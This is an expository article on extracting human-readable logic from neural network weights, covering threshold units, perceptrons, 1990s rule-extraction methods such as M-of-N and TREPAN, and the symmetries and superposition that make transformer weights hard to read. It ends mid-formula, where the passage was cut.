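# Reading human-understandable logic from the weights of trained neural networks

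## What the weights of a single threshold unit say

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In a modern network, a training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The result is a program that nobody wrote and that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Interpretability is the field that studies what such networks compute. Much of its work consists of running a network and recording its activations, the values that its units take on a particular input. The weights, unlike the activations, are the same for every input, and together with how the units are connected they determine what the network will do even on inputs that nobody has tried. A logical rule worked out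 from the weights would therefore cover every input.

Reading logic from the weights of a very small network takes only pencil and paper, and two researchers had a general procedure for it in 1943. Nobody has such a procedure for a language model with billions of weights. The simplest case, a single threshold unit, shows what the 1943 procedure relied on.

### Reading the rule off the numbers

A threshold unit has inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has a weight w for each input and a single threshold θ. It outputs 1, or "fires", when

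w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and outputs 0 otherwise. Take a unit with three inputs a, b and c and weights 3, 2 and 2. Only eight combinations of inputs exist, so a short table covers everything the unit can do.

| Inputs that are on | Weighted sum | Output at threshold 4 | Output at threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b alone, or c alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 4 | 1 | 0 |
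| a and b, or a and c | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 7 | 1 | 1 |

With threshold 4, the rule is "any two of the three". With threshold 5, the pair b and c no longer reaches the threshold, so the rule becomes "a, and at least one of b and c". With threshold 3, it would be "a, or both b and c". The weights are the same in all three cases, so they do not determine the rule without the threshold.

The general procedure is to find the sets of inputs whose weights together reach or exceed the threshold, keep only those that would fall short if they lost any member, and join them with OR. Negative weights must first be converted. For example, a weight of −2 on an input d is equivalent to a weight of +2 on "not d" with the threshold raised by 2. The procedure requires only the weights, the threshold and the names of the inputs. Checking the answer means testing every input combination, of which there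 are eight for three inputs and 2,097,152 for 21.

A unit's weights and threshold determine its rule, but many different settings give the same rule. Weights of 1, 1, 1 with threshold 2 also give "any two of the three", and so do weights of 100, 99 and 98 with threshold 150. Any setting works if each weight alone is below the threshold and each pair of weights adds up to at least the threshold. Infinitely many settings satisfy these six inequalities. In the example with threshold 4, the rule treats a and b exactly alike, so it would be a mistake to infer from a's larger weight of 3 that a matters more.

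Minsky and Papert (1967) showed in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that if a threshold unit can compute a rule, and some reordering of the inputs leaves the rule unchanged, then some unit computes it with equal weights on the inputs that trade places. The proof averages the weights over such reorderings. For example, "any two of three" ignores the order of the inputs, so the weights (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3) all implement it at threshold 4. Adding the three inequalities gives a unit with weights 7, 7, 7 and threshold 12, which fires on any two inputs (14) but on no single one (7). The rule therefore doesn't depend on the difference between 3 and 2. At threshold 5, the difference matters because the unit with weights (3, 2, 2) fires only when the first input and at least one other are on.

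Whether a rule is readable also depends on the language used to state it. For a unit with 21 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 11, the rule in English is "at least 11 of the 21", a majority vote. Written as a list of cases (an OR of ANDs), the rule needs one term for each of the 352,716 possible sets of 11 inputs. None of these terms is redundant, because each is the only one that is true when exactly its 11 inputs are on. Nested brackets shorten the formula, just as "a and (b or c), or b and c" is a little shorter than the three-term version of "any two of three", but few readers would recognise a majority vote in the result. Phrases of the form "at least M of N" avoid the problem, which is why early programs for extracting rules from small trained networks used them. They help only when the weights fall into a few groups, with roughly equal weights in each. If 21 weights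 all differ in ways that matter to the rule, the shortest description may well be the inequality itself, and it is debatable whether restating it explains anything.

### Designed logic and learned weights

The unit comes from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which treated a nerve cell as an all-or-none device. The cell fires when the number of its active excitatory connections exceeds a threshold, but it cannot fire while any inhibitory connection is active. The weights are counts of connections. The paper's first theorem applies the reading procedure described above to a whole net. For each neuron, the procedure collects the sets of input neurons whose connections together exceed the threshold. The neuron fires exactly when, one time step earlier, every member of at least one such set fired and no inhibitory input did. In any net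 without loops, working backwards and substituting these formulas into each other gives every neuron a formula that contains only the sensory inputs.

McCulloch and Pitts's second theorem goes the other way, from formula to net, and they used it to build nets to specification. One example reproduces an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then removed produces a feeling of heat. They first wrote formulas for when each output neuron should fire. The "heat" neuron should fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron should fire if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They then built the net from the innermost brackets of the formulas outwards, using two intermediate neurons. One relays the cold signal with a delay of one step, and the other fires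 when cold has just stopped. The net is easy to read because they chose what each neuron would mean before connecting it.

McCulloch and Pitts noted that "an indefinite number of topologically different nets" will realise any one formula, and that observed behaviour does not determine the net that produced it.

Fifteen years later Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, rejected this approach as a theory of the brain. He wrote that models in this tradition were "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms" and required far more exact wiring than a nervous system could have. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) instead proposes a machine with three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a retina. Association units are threshold units, each with excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly scattered points on the retina. Response units collect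 signals from a random selection of association units. Learning leaves the wiring fixed and changes only one number per association unit, its "value", which sets the strength of every signal the unit sends. In the simplest version, the value goes up by one for each unit of time in which the association unit is active.

The perceptron is not very transparent, although early networks are often described that way. Suppose an association unit has five excitatory and five inhibitory retinal points and a threshold of 2. The unit fires when at least two more of its excitatory points than its inhibitory points are lit, and someone with the wiring diagram can state exactly which points those are. But the points can lie anywhere on the retina, so no ordinary word describes the images that meet this condition. Training then assigns the unit a value, say 40. A reader who knew every learned value would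 know how much weight the machine gives to several thousand such conditions, but still could not describe what it classifies as a square.

Rosenblatt did not expect anyone to read logic from a perceptron's weights. He chose probability theory over symbolic logic because he wanted a mathematics for systems whose exact structure is unknown. He predicted learning curves from six overall quantities, such as the number of association units and the number of connections each one receives, and none of the six was an individual weight. He also argued against the view that a person who understood the brain's "wiring diagram" could in principle discover what it remembers. He held that any one memory in a perceptron may draw on a large share of the cells, so removing some of them weakens all memories slightly without erasing any particular one. When Rosenblatt (1962) later defended the perceptron as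 "an analyzable model", the sort of analysis available was laws about populations of units.

A perceptron's weights can be easy to read when the tests they apply to have clear meanings. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron broadly as a weighted vote over any set of partial tests of the input. It illustrates the definition with a seesaw that has seven equally spaced positions, some of which hold pebbles. The seesaw tips to the right when the sum of (i − 4) over the occupied positions i is greater than zero. The weights are therefore −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each is a position's signed distance from the pivot. The random perceptron, which Minsky and Papert say was the form Rosenblatt's group studied most, uses the same arithmetic. Its weights are harder to read because a random Boolean function of the retina usually has no clear meaning to a reader, unlike "a pebble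 at position 6".

Minsky and Papert also doubted the claim about distributed memory. They suspected that when a perceptron succeeded, a relatively small part of the network was usually responsible, but they gave no measurements to support this. If they were right, there may have been more to read in those machines than Rosenblatt supposed, though a reader would first have had to find the part that mattered.

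### What one layer cannot compute, and what a hidden layer adds

No single threshold unit can compute some rules, so those rules have no single set of weights to read. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), "a or b, and not both". Suppose a unit with weights u and v and threshold θ computed it. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ > 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so u ≥ θ and v ≥ θ. Then u + v ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which contradicts XOR. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules on two inputs, all except XOR and its opposite, "a and b agree". With three inputs it can compute 104 of 256, and the share keeps shrinking as the number of inputs grows.

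The best-known theorem in *Perceptrons* relies on the same arithmetic. Suppose each partial test depends only on a small patch of the retina, and the machine compares a weighted sum of the tests from all patches with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that no such machine can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof uses a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected if either end alone is altered, but is disconnected if both are. To classify these figures correctly, the machine needs a total that rises from below the threshold to above it when either end alone is altered. No patch is large enough to cover both ends, so altering both raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

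Even when the tests can look at distant points, some simple rules require a great many tests and very large weights. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert studied parity, the rule "an odd number of inputs are on", of which XOR is the two-input case. They proved that at least one partial test must depend on every input. If the tests are simple conjunctions ("all the points in this set are on"), the machine needs every possible conjunction, and the weights grow very rapidly. For the total to clear the threshold by a fixed margin, the average weight on conjunctions of 20 points must exceed a million in magnitude. Storing all the weights then takes twice as many bits as listing every pattern with an even number of inputs on. Someone reading the weights would therefore have more to read than someone reading the list, even though the rule can be stated in one short English phrase.

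Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Papert (1988) wrote that it had demonstrated "something much less than this", namely serious limits on networks with one layer. A second layer disposes of XOR at once. The 1967 paper already contains the formula, which builds XOR out of two threshold units joined by OR:

- Unit h₁ fires when a − b ≥ 1, that is, when a is on and b is off.
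- Unit h₂ fires when b − a ≥ 1, that is, when b is on and a is off.
- The output unit fires when h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.

Units such as h₁ and h₂, which are neither inputs nor outputs of the network, form a hidden layer. Reading the output unit alone gives "h₁ or h₂", which is correct but useless until we know what h₁ and h₂ compute. This is easy to work out here because the hidden units take their inputs directly from a and b.

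Another network also computes XOR. Let h₁ fire when a + b ≥ 1 ("at least one") and h₂ when a + b ≥ 2 ("both"), and let the output fire when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1, so that the output unit computes "h₁ and not h₂". A third network replaces "both" with "not both", flips the sign of h₂'s outgoing weight and adjusts the output threshold to match. All three networks give the same output on every input. The weight from h₂ to the output is −1 in the second network and +1 in the third, and a reader cannot interpret either sign without knowing what h₂ stands for.

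The reader also needs a name for the unit that receives the signal. Without one, a reader who has worked out that h₂ means "both" knows only that "both" counts for or against something unidentified. In a network with one hidden layer, the reader can work forwards from the named inputs. With many layers, each unit's inputs are hidden units whose own meanings are in question, and an early error or vague name carries through to everything after it. McCulloch and Pitts's substitution method still applies in principle to layered threshold units and yields a correct formula over the original inputs, but the formula can grow very quickly with each layer. Complexity theorists have since shown formally that some questions about why a network gave its answer are computationally easy for a single perceptron but hard for deeper networks.

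Hidden layers can also make a rule shorter. Suppose the inputs are divided into three large groups, A, B and C. One hidden unit fires when more inputs are on in A than in C, another fires when more are on in B than in C, and the output unit requires both. This rule takes three units and can be stated in one sentence. Minsky and Papert proved that a single weighted vote over conjunctions cannot match it with conjunctions of any fixed size, because the conjunctions must grow without limit as the groups grow. Without the hidden units' two concepts, "more A than C" and "more B than C", the description becomes enormous. A trained network may well contain intermediate concepts that shorten its rule in this way, but they are not labeled in its weights.

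### From single units to transformers

Modern networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. In the first XOR network above, the matrix from the inputs to the hidden layer has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the vector, or list, of inputs (a, b) gives all the layer's weighted sums at once, (a − b, b − a). Each unit then applies its threshold to its sum.

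Without thresholds, two successive layers would be equivalent to a single layer whose matrix is the product of the two. In the XOR network, multiplying the output weights (1, 1) by the hidden-layer matrix gives (0, 0), so the product shows no effect of a or b on the output. The second and third XOR networks also give (0, 0). All three networks can compute XOR only because the hidden units apply thresholds between the two matrices, a step that engineers call the nonlinearity.

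Current networks rarely use a hard threshold, because of how they are trained. Training begins with more or less random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a one-weight network outputs w times x, the input is 2, the desired output is 6 and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step of one tenth of that size raises w to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Training a large network repeats this step for all its weights many thousands of times.

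Gradient-based training doesn't work with a hard threshold, because a tiny change to a weight almost never flips the output and the slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere. Designers instead use functions with usable slopes. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs 0 when the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. A learned number called the bias, which the unit adds to its sum, sets the threshold. Because the output is now a quantity, a description of the unit has to say how large the output is instead of giving a rule such as "any two of three".

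Gradient descent does not by itself select for weights that people find easy to read. If (3, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1) fit the examples equally well, it may produce either, depending on the starting point and details of the procedure.

The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for each token that might come next.

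Two kinds of component operate in between. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the mixture back into the stream. People often call the proportions "attention weights", but in the terms used above they are activations, because they change with every input. Only the four matrices consist of weights.

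The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It has one hidden layer. One matrix leads from the stream to the hidden units (the neurons), a nonlinearity follows, and a second matrix leads back to the stream. Each neuron compares a weighted sum with a bias, so it closely resembles a threshold unit. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, the stream has 768 numbers at each position, and each of the 12 MLPs has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. A reader can print them all and write down the neuron's inequality exactly as for a, b and c, but the inputs are now the 768 entries of the stream, which have no names.

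## Extracting rules from small trained networks

In the second half of the 1980s, gradient descent made networks with hidden layers practical to train, and engineers soon applied them to problems such as medical diagnosis, where a user may want reasons as well as an answer. Researchers looked for ways to turn trained networks into if-then rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and count 81 distinct methods in 89 papers. Many appeared in the 1990s. Interest then faded, possibly because interest in neural networks did, but it has revived in recent years.

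Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internals, and later surveys have mostly kept their terms. A decompositional method writes a rule for every hidden unit and output unit, then substitutes the rules into each other until the rules for the outputs contain only inputs, much as McCulloch and Pitts did with their nets. A pedagogical method runs the network on many inputs and fits rules to its outputs, without examining the internals. Eclectic methods examine the internals but produce rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

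The same taxonomy lists criteria for judging the extracted rules. Accuracy is how often the rules give the true answer, and fidelity is how often they give the network's answer. If a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly, rules that classify all 100 correctly have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. Comprehensibility is harder to define, so researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Fidelity matters more than accuracy for understanding the network, but it is still a weak test, because rules can match the network's outputs on every case in a sample and yet describe a different computation.

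### Searching for sets of inputs that reach the threshold

The simplest decompositional method uses a computer to apply the pencil-and-paper procedure for a threshold unit to each hidden and output unit in turn. Trained units of that period did not have hard thresholds. Most used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose output is near 0 when the weighted sum is well below the threshold and near 1 when it is well above. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) assume that every trained unit always has an output near 0 or 1, and note that making the curve steeper achieves this. Each connection then carries either its full weight or nothing.

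The subset search first checks whether any single weight exceeds the threshold. It then tries pairs, triples and so on, and finally deletes every rule that a shorter one makes redundant. Negative weights require a second search. Suppose the weights of a set of positively weighted inputs sum to 3 more than the threshold. Any set of negatively weighted inputs whose weights sum to less than −3 can turn the unit off, so the rule must also require at least one input in each such set to be off.

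A unit with n incoming connections has 2ⁿ sets of connections, which is 128 for seven connections, about a million for 20, and about 4 × 10⁶⁸ for 228, the number of inputs in one of the DNA networks that Towell and Shavlik studied. Early researchers therefore restricted which sets they searched. In their 1988 work on medical diagnosis, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, they still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Some rules, such as a majority vote over many inputs, are long in this format however one finds them, so a faster search would not have solved this problem.

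### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists were often equivalent to one short rule. In one of their examples, a unit has equal positive weights from inputs B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. The subset search returns four rules, which together amount to "at least three of B, C, D and not-E". Their own algorithm, M-of-N, looks for rules of this form directly. It treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so it can work with a few groups instead of a huge number of subsets.

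An earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the algorithm on a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights from inputs A, C and F are close to 6.1, and those from B, D, E and G are close to 1.1.

1. Cluster the weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with one group of three and one of four.
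2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 6.1 for the first group and 1.1 for the second.
3. Drop any group that cannot change the outcome. If only one of A, C and F is on, then even with all four small inputs on the sum is 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. If two of them are on, the sum is at least 12.2, which exceeds the threshold without any help. The group of four never makes a difference, so it goes.
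4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds of all the units, because the earlier steps may have changed when they fire. This unit does not need it.
5. Write the unit as an inequality: Z fires when 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are on) exceeds 10.9.
6. Remove the numbers where possible. The rule becomes "at least two of A, C and F".

Step 6 sometimes produces several rules instead of a single phrase. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that fires when 5.1 times the number of active inputs in a group of four, plus 3.5 times the number in a group of three, exceeds 10. Three rules replace this inequality: the unit fires if there are two active inputs in the first group, one in the first and two in the second, or three in the second. If replacing an inequality would take more than five rules, the program keeps the inequality.

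Step 3 also has a second test, which uses the training examples. Suppose Z's threshold were 10.4. One large input and all four small ones would make the unit fire, so the small group could matter. The program runs the training examples with that group's input set to zero, and drops the group if the unit's response never changes. Unlike the first test, this one doesn't guarantee that the rule holds for untried inputs. If no training example has exactly one large input and all four small ones on, the program will again return "at least two of A, C and F", which is wrong for those inputs.

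But the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while the subset search's running time grows exponentially. Alexander and Mozer avoided the full search in another way in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. They defined templates, each marking out the region of possible weight values that corresponds to a particular symbolic expression, and looked for the template that best matched a unit's weights.

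### Where the names of the hidden units came from

A rule such as "at least two of A, C and F" is useful only if A, C and F mean something. The hidden units in Towell and Shavlik's networks had names before training began, because they built each network with KBANN ("knowledge-based artificial neural networks"), a program that translates an expert's rules into a starting network. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) describes the translation. The facts in the rules become input units, the intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and the final conclusion becomes the output unit. Large weights connect each conclusion to its conditions. KBANN then adds connections with weights at or near zero, so that training can bring in inputs the expert left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

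One of Towell and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of bacterial DNA where the cell's machinery attaches to read a gene. Rules from the biological literature required contact at two sites, about 10 and 35 nucleotides (DNA letters) before the start of the gene, and a suitable "conformation", or twist of the helix. The starting network therefore had hidden units for "minus-10", "minus-35", "contact" and "conformation", so Towell and Shavlik already had a name for the rule they later extracted from the minus-10 unit.

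This works only if each unit's meaning stays roughly the same during training. Towell and Shavlik reported that meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they inspected, but they did not measure this. They also explained that if the expert's rules lack a concept the task requires, training alters existing units to represent it, and the old labels become misleading.

Starting from rules could also make a network more accurate. Shavlik reports that when each of 106 DNA sequences was held out in turn for testing, the KBANN network made four errors, while a standard network with random starting weights and the same number of hidden units made eight. The advantage was greatest when training examples were scarce. On tasks where his group could collect enough examples, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate.

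### Results on DNA sequences

The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The network had one input for each of the four possible letters at each position, for a total of 228 inputs, and about 3,000 connections. The original rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 examples, which gave them an accuracy of 50% because half the examples were not promoters. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples of 60 nucleotides each and started from 21 textbook rules with an accuracy of 61%.

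They tested accuracy with ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from the subset search and from three programs that learn or revise rules without a neural network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were only as accurate as those from the two non-neural programs available for comparison, so using a network did not improve accuracy there. The subset rules were much less accurate. The subset search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, even with a cap on the number of subsets, while M-of-N produced nine rules for promoters.

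Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, and separated the cases that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong.

| Task | Method | Agreement with the network, overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
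| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row cannot be exactly right, since 98% and 10% cannot average to 99%, but the table still shows that the rules agree with the network when it is right and usually disagree when it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes some overfitting, the network's adjustments to accidents of its training data. That makes the rules better classifiers but also a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which a safety inspector would most want to find.

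The nine promoter rules are not easy to read either. Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky", and five of the nine still contain numerical weights. One of the tidier rules requires the minus-10 site to have at least two of the letters C, A and T at three given positions, and none of a list of forbidden letters. The list forbids C, G and T at the second position, so that position must hold an A, although the "two of three" wording suggests that A is optional. The rules do show that the network had learned to disregard conformation, since none of them mentions it. One of the non-neural programs also dropped conformation, which suggests that it was of little use for this data.

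A set of artificial puzzles allowed a stricter test, because the correct rules were known and there were only 432 possible inputs. Towell and Shavlik started KBANN from deliberately damaged versions of these rules and trained the networks on increasingly large samples. For the first puzzle, M-of-N recovered the original rules in four of five versions and added some useless conditions in the fifth. For the second, "exactly two of six conditions hold", networks started from seven of the 15 damaged versions could not learn even their training data. M-of-N extracted the correct rules from every network that learned the problem. In most versions, the extracted rules classified all 432 inputs correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed.

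### Querying the network without opening it

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) takes the pedagogical approach with a program called TREPAN. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification, and its tests can have the M-of-N form. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with after each branching, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and run the network to label them, so it has at least 1,000 inputs for choosing each test. It always extends the tree at the point where doing so could most reduce disagreement with the network, calculated as the fraction of inputs that reach that point multiplied by the share of them on which the tree and the network disagree.

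Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units and limited each tree to 15 tests. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
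| Promoters (larger data set) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were small, averaging 9 to 12 tests. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used 10 tests and C4.5 used 155. But the promoter tree disagreed with its network on about one test sequence in seven, and it matched the true answers slightly more often than it matched the network. TREPAN also generates its inputs by drawing each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so many of these inputs may combine values that never occur together in practice.

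TREPAN does not use the weights. Craven and Shavlik present this as a strength, because the program works with any network design or training method and could describe a classifier that is not a neural network equally well. But without the weights, TREPAN cannot distinguish between networks that produce the same outputs in different ways, such as the three networks for XOR.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses a network's weights to check proposed rules, through a method called validity interval analysis. A proposed rule restricts the inputs to certain ranges, and the method uses linear programming to calculate the possible ranges of activation throughout the network. If the opposite output is impossible within those ranges, the rule holds for every input it covers, including inputs outside any data set. The method doesn't require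 the hidden units' activations to be near 0 or 1. Craven and Shavlik objected that Thrun had no search procedure for finding concise sets of rules to check.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton suits such a network better than if-then rules over a fixed list of inputs. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Parity, which was so hard for a single-layer vote, takes an automaton only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", with a switch between them at every 1.

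Between 1989 and 1992, two research groups extracted automata from recurrent networks by a similar procedure, which Shavlik describes. They recorded the network's hidden states as it read strings, grouped similar ones into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton. They then ran the training strings through the network to see which cluster followed which, and removed redundant states with a standard algorithm. The researchers read patterns across all the hidden units, so no single unit needed a meaning of its own. However, they read these patterns from activations rather than weights, and the result depended on the clusters. Clusters that are too coarse merge states that the network treats differently, while overly fine ones make the automaton needlessly large.

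In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav dealt with this by adjusting the grouping during extraction. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the first kind. For the second, they compared the proposed automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states. When the two disagreed, either the automaton was wrong and the program used the counterexample to correct it, or the division was too coarse and the program refined it. Some of the counterexamples exposed errors in networks that had scored perfectly on their test data. Agreement with the division doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree on every string, but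 the method handled much larger hidden states than the early experiments did. Other researchers have since turned extracted state machines into program code.

### What changes in deep networks

According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, most rule-extraction methods suit networks with no more than three hidden layers. One obstacle is the amount of computation required, and theorists have proved that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist for some versions of the task. Decompositional methods also depend on conditions that deep networks do not meet, a problem that even unlimited computing power would not solve.

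The first is a small number of inputs that matter. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights, too many to search through every subset. M-of-N helps only if the weights fall into a few groups, and Towell and Shavlik warned that networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. If hundreds of modest weights are spread evenly, clustering must either merge weights that differ or keep too many groups to read. Dropping small weights is also risky, since Towell and Shavlik traced most of their rules' errors to the combined effect of many weak connections.

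The methods also rely on hidden units that are either on or off, whereas a ReLU unit can output any non-negative number. Language models are not built from an expert's rules, so their hidden units have no names taken from such rules.

Some more recent methods relax the on/off condition. DeepRED extends an earlier single-layer method to networks with several hidden layers. It fits decision trees that predict each unit's activation from the units that feed into it, then merges the resulting rules across layers. A successor, REM-D, saves time and memory by merging rules as soon as it generates them. The running time of both methods can grow exponentially with network depth and training set size, a problem that a third method, ECLAIRE, was designed to avoid. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class all three as decompositional, although the trees are learned from activations recorded on data rather than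 read from the weights. Progress so far has mainly been in reducing running time and memory use. Rule sets from large networks can still contain many redundant or irrelevant rules, and the reviewers call for better ways to prune them.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider query-only methods the most suitable for deep networks, but warn that these methods give an approximation that may be incomplete or inaccurate. Their recommendation in effect abandons the attempt to read logic from weights. They doubt the unit-by-unit approach mainly because, in a deep network, many hidden units together encode each concept, and each unit helps encode many concepts. Even a correct rule for one neuron might therefore have no meaning a person could name, and the useful intermediate terms might be patterns of activity across groups of neurons.

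## Why one weight in a deep network has no fixed meaning

A deep network is hard to read for several reasons besides its unnamed hidden units. The least serious is that its weights are partly arbitrary.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping the two hidden units of the first XOR network, along with their weights, changes the list of numbers but not the function. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 small can be reordered in the same way, and the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. This arbitrary order causes little trouble when reading a single network but more when comparing two, since neuron 14 in one may have the same role as neuron 2,071 in the other.

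Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, also leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weights 3 and 2, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 6 can be replaced by one with incoming weights 30 and 20, a bias of −40 and an outgoing weight of 0.6. The new unit's activation is ten times the original on every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. This isn't exact for GPT-2's neurons, which use a smoother curve. A reader therefore can't tell whether an incoming weight of 30 is large without looking at what comes after it.

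The residual stream allows still more freedom. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read them by the inverse of M, leaves the model's function unchanged, although every entry of the word vectors may change. Most transformers also rescale the stream to a standard size before each component reads it, which restricts M roughly to rotations, but a rotation is enough to change every individual weight. So there is no reason to expect any particular entry of the stream to mean anything. Attention heads have a similar freedom in their query and key matrices. MLP neurons don't, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis.

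None of these changes affects the product of the weights along a path. In the rescaling example, 3 × 6 and 30 × 0.6 are both 18, and in the residual stream, M and its inverse cancel. A reader can therefore read these products instead of individual weights, provided that each path starts and ends at something with a meaning of its own.

### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious candidates for such endpoints, and they work quite well in some networks. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the image classifier InceptionV1, where many neurons in the early layers clearly correspond to one visual feature, such as a curve in a particular orientation. They report that neurons in large language models seem rarely to correspond to one clean feature. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

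Suppose three neurons combine three features, A, B and C, so that their activations are n₁ = A + B, n₂ = A + C and n₃ = B + C. A later unit adds these activations with weights +1, +1 and −1. Its sum is (A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C) = 2A, so it detects only A. Someone who looked only at the −1 would conclude that B and C count against whatever the unit detects. In fact neither has any effect, because n₃ cancels the contribution of B through n₁ and of C through n₂. Interpreting the −1 therefore requires knowing the other two weights and how the neurons mix the features.

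If a network has as many neurons as features, a reader who knew how the features were mixed could undo the mixing and rewrite the weights in terms of A, B and C. Finding the features would still be a problem, but the rewritten weights would not mix them. If the network has more features than neurons, even the rewritten weights mix features.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied this situation, which they call superposition, in networks small enough to understand completely. Their model receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter vector Wx, and tries to restore the original list:

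x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

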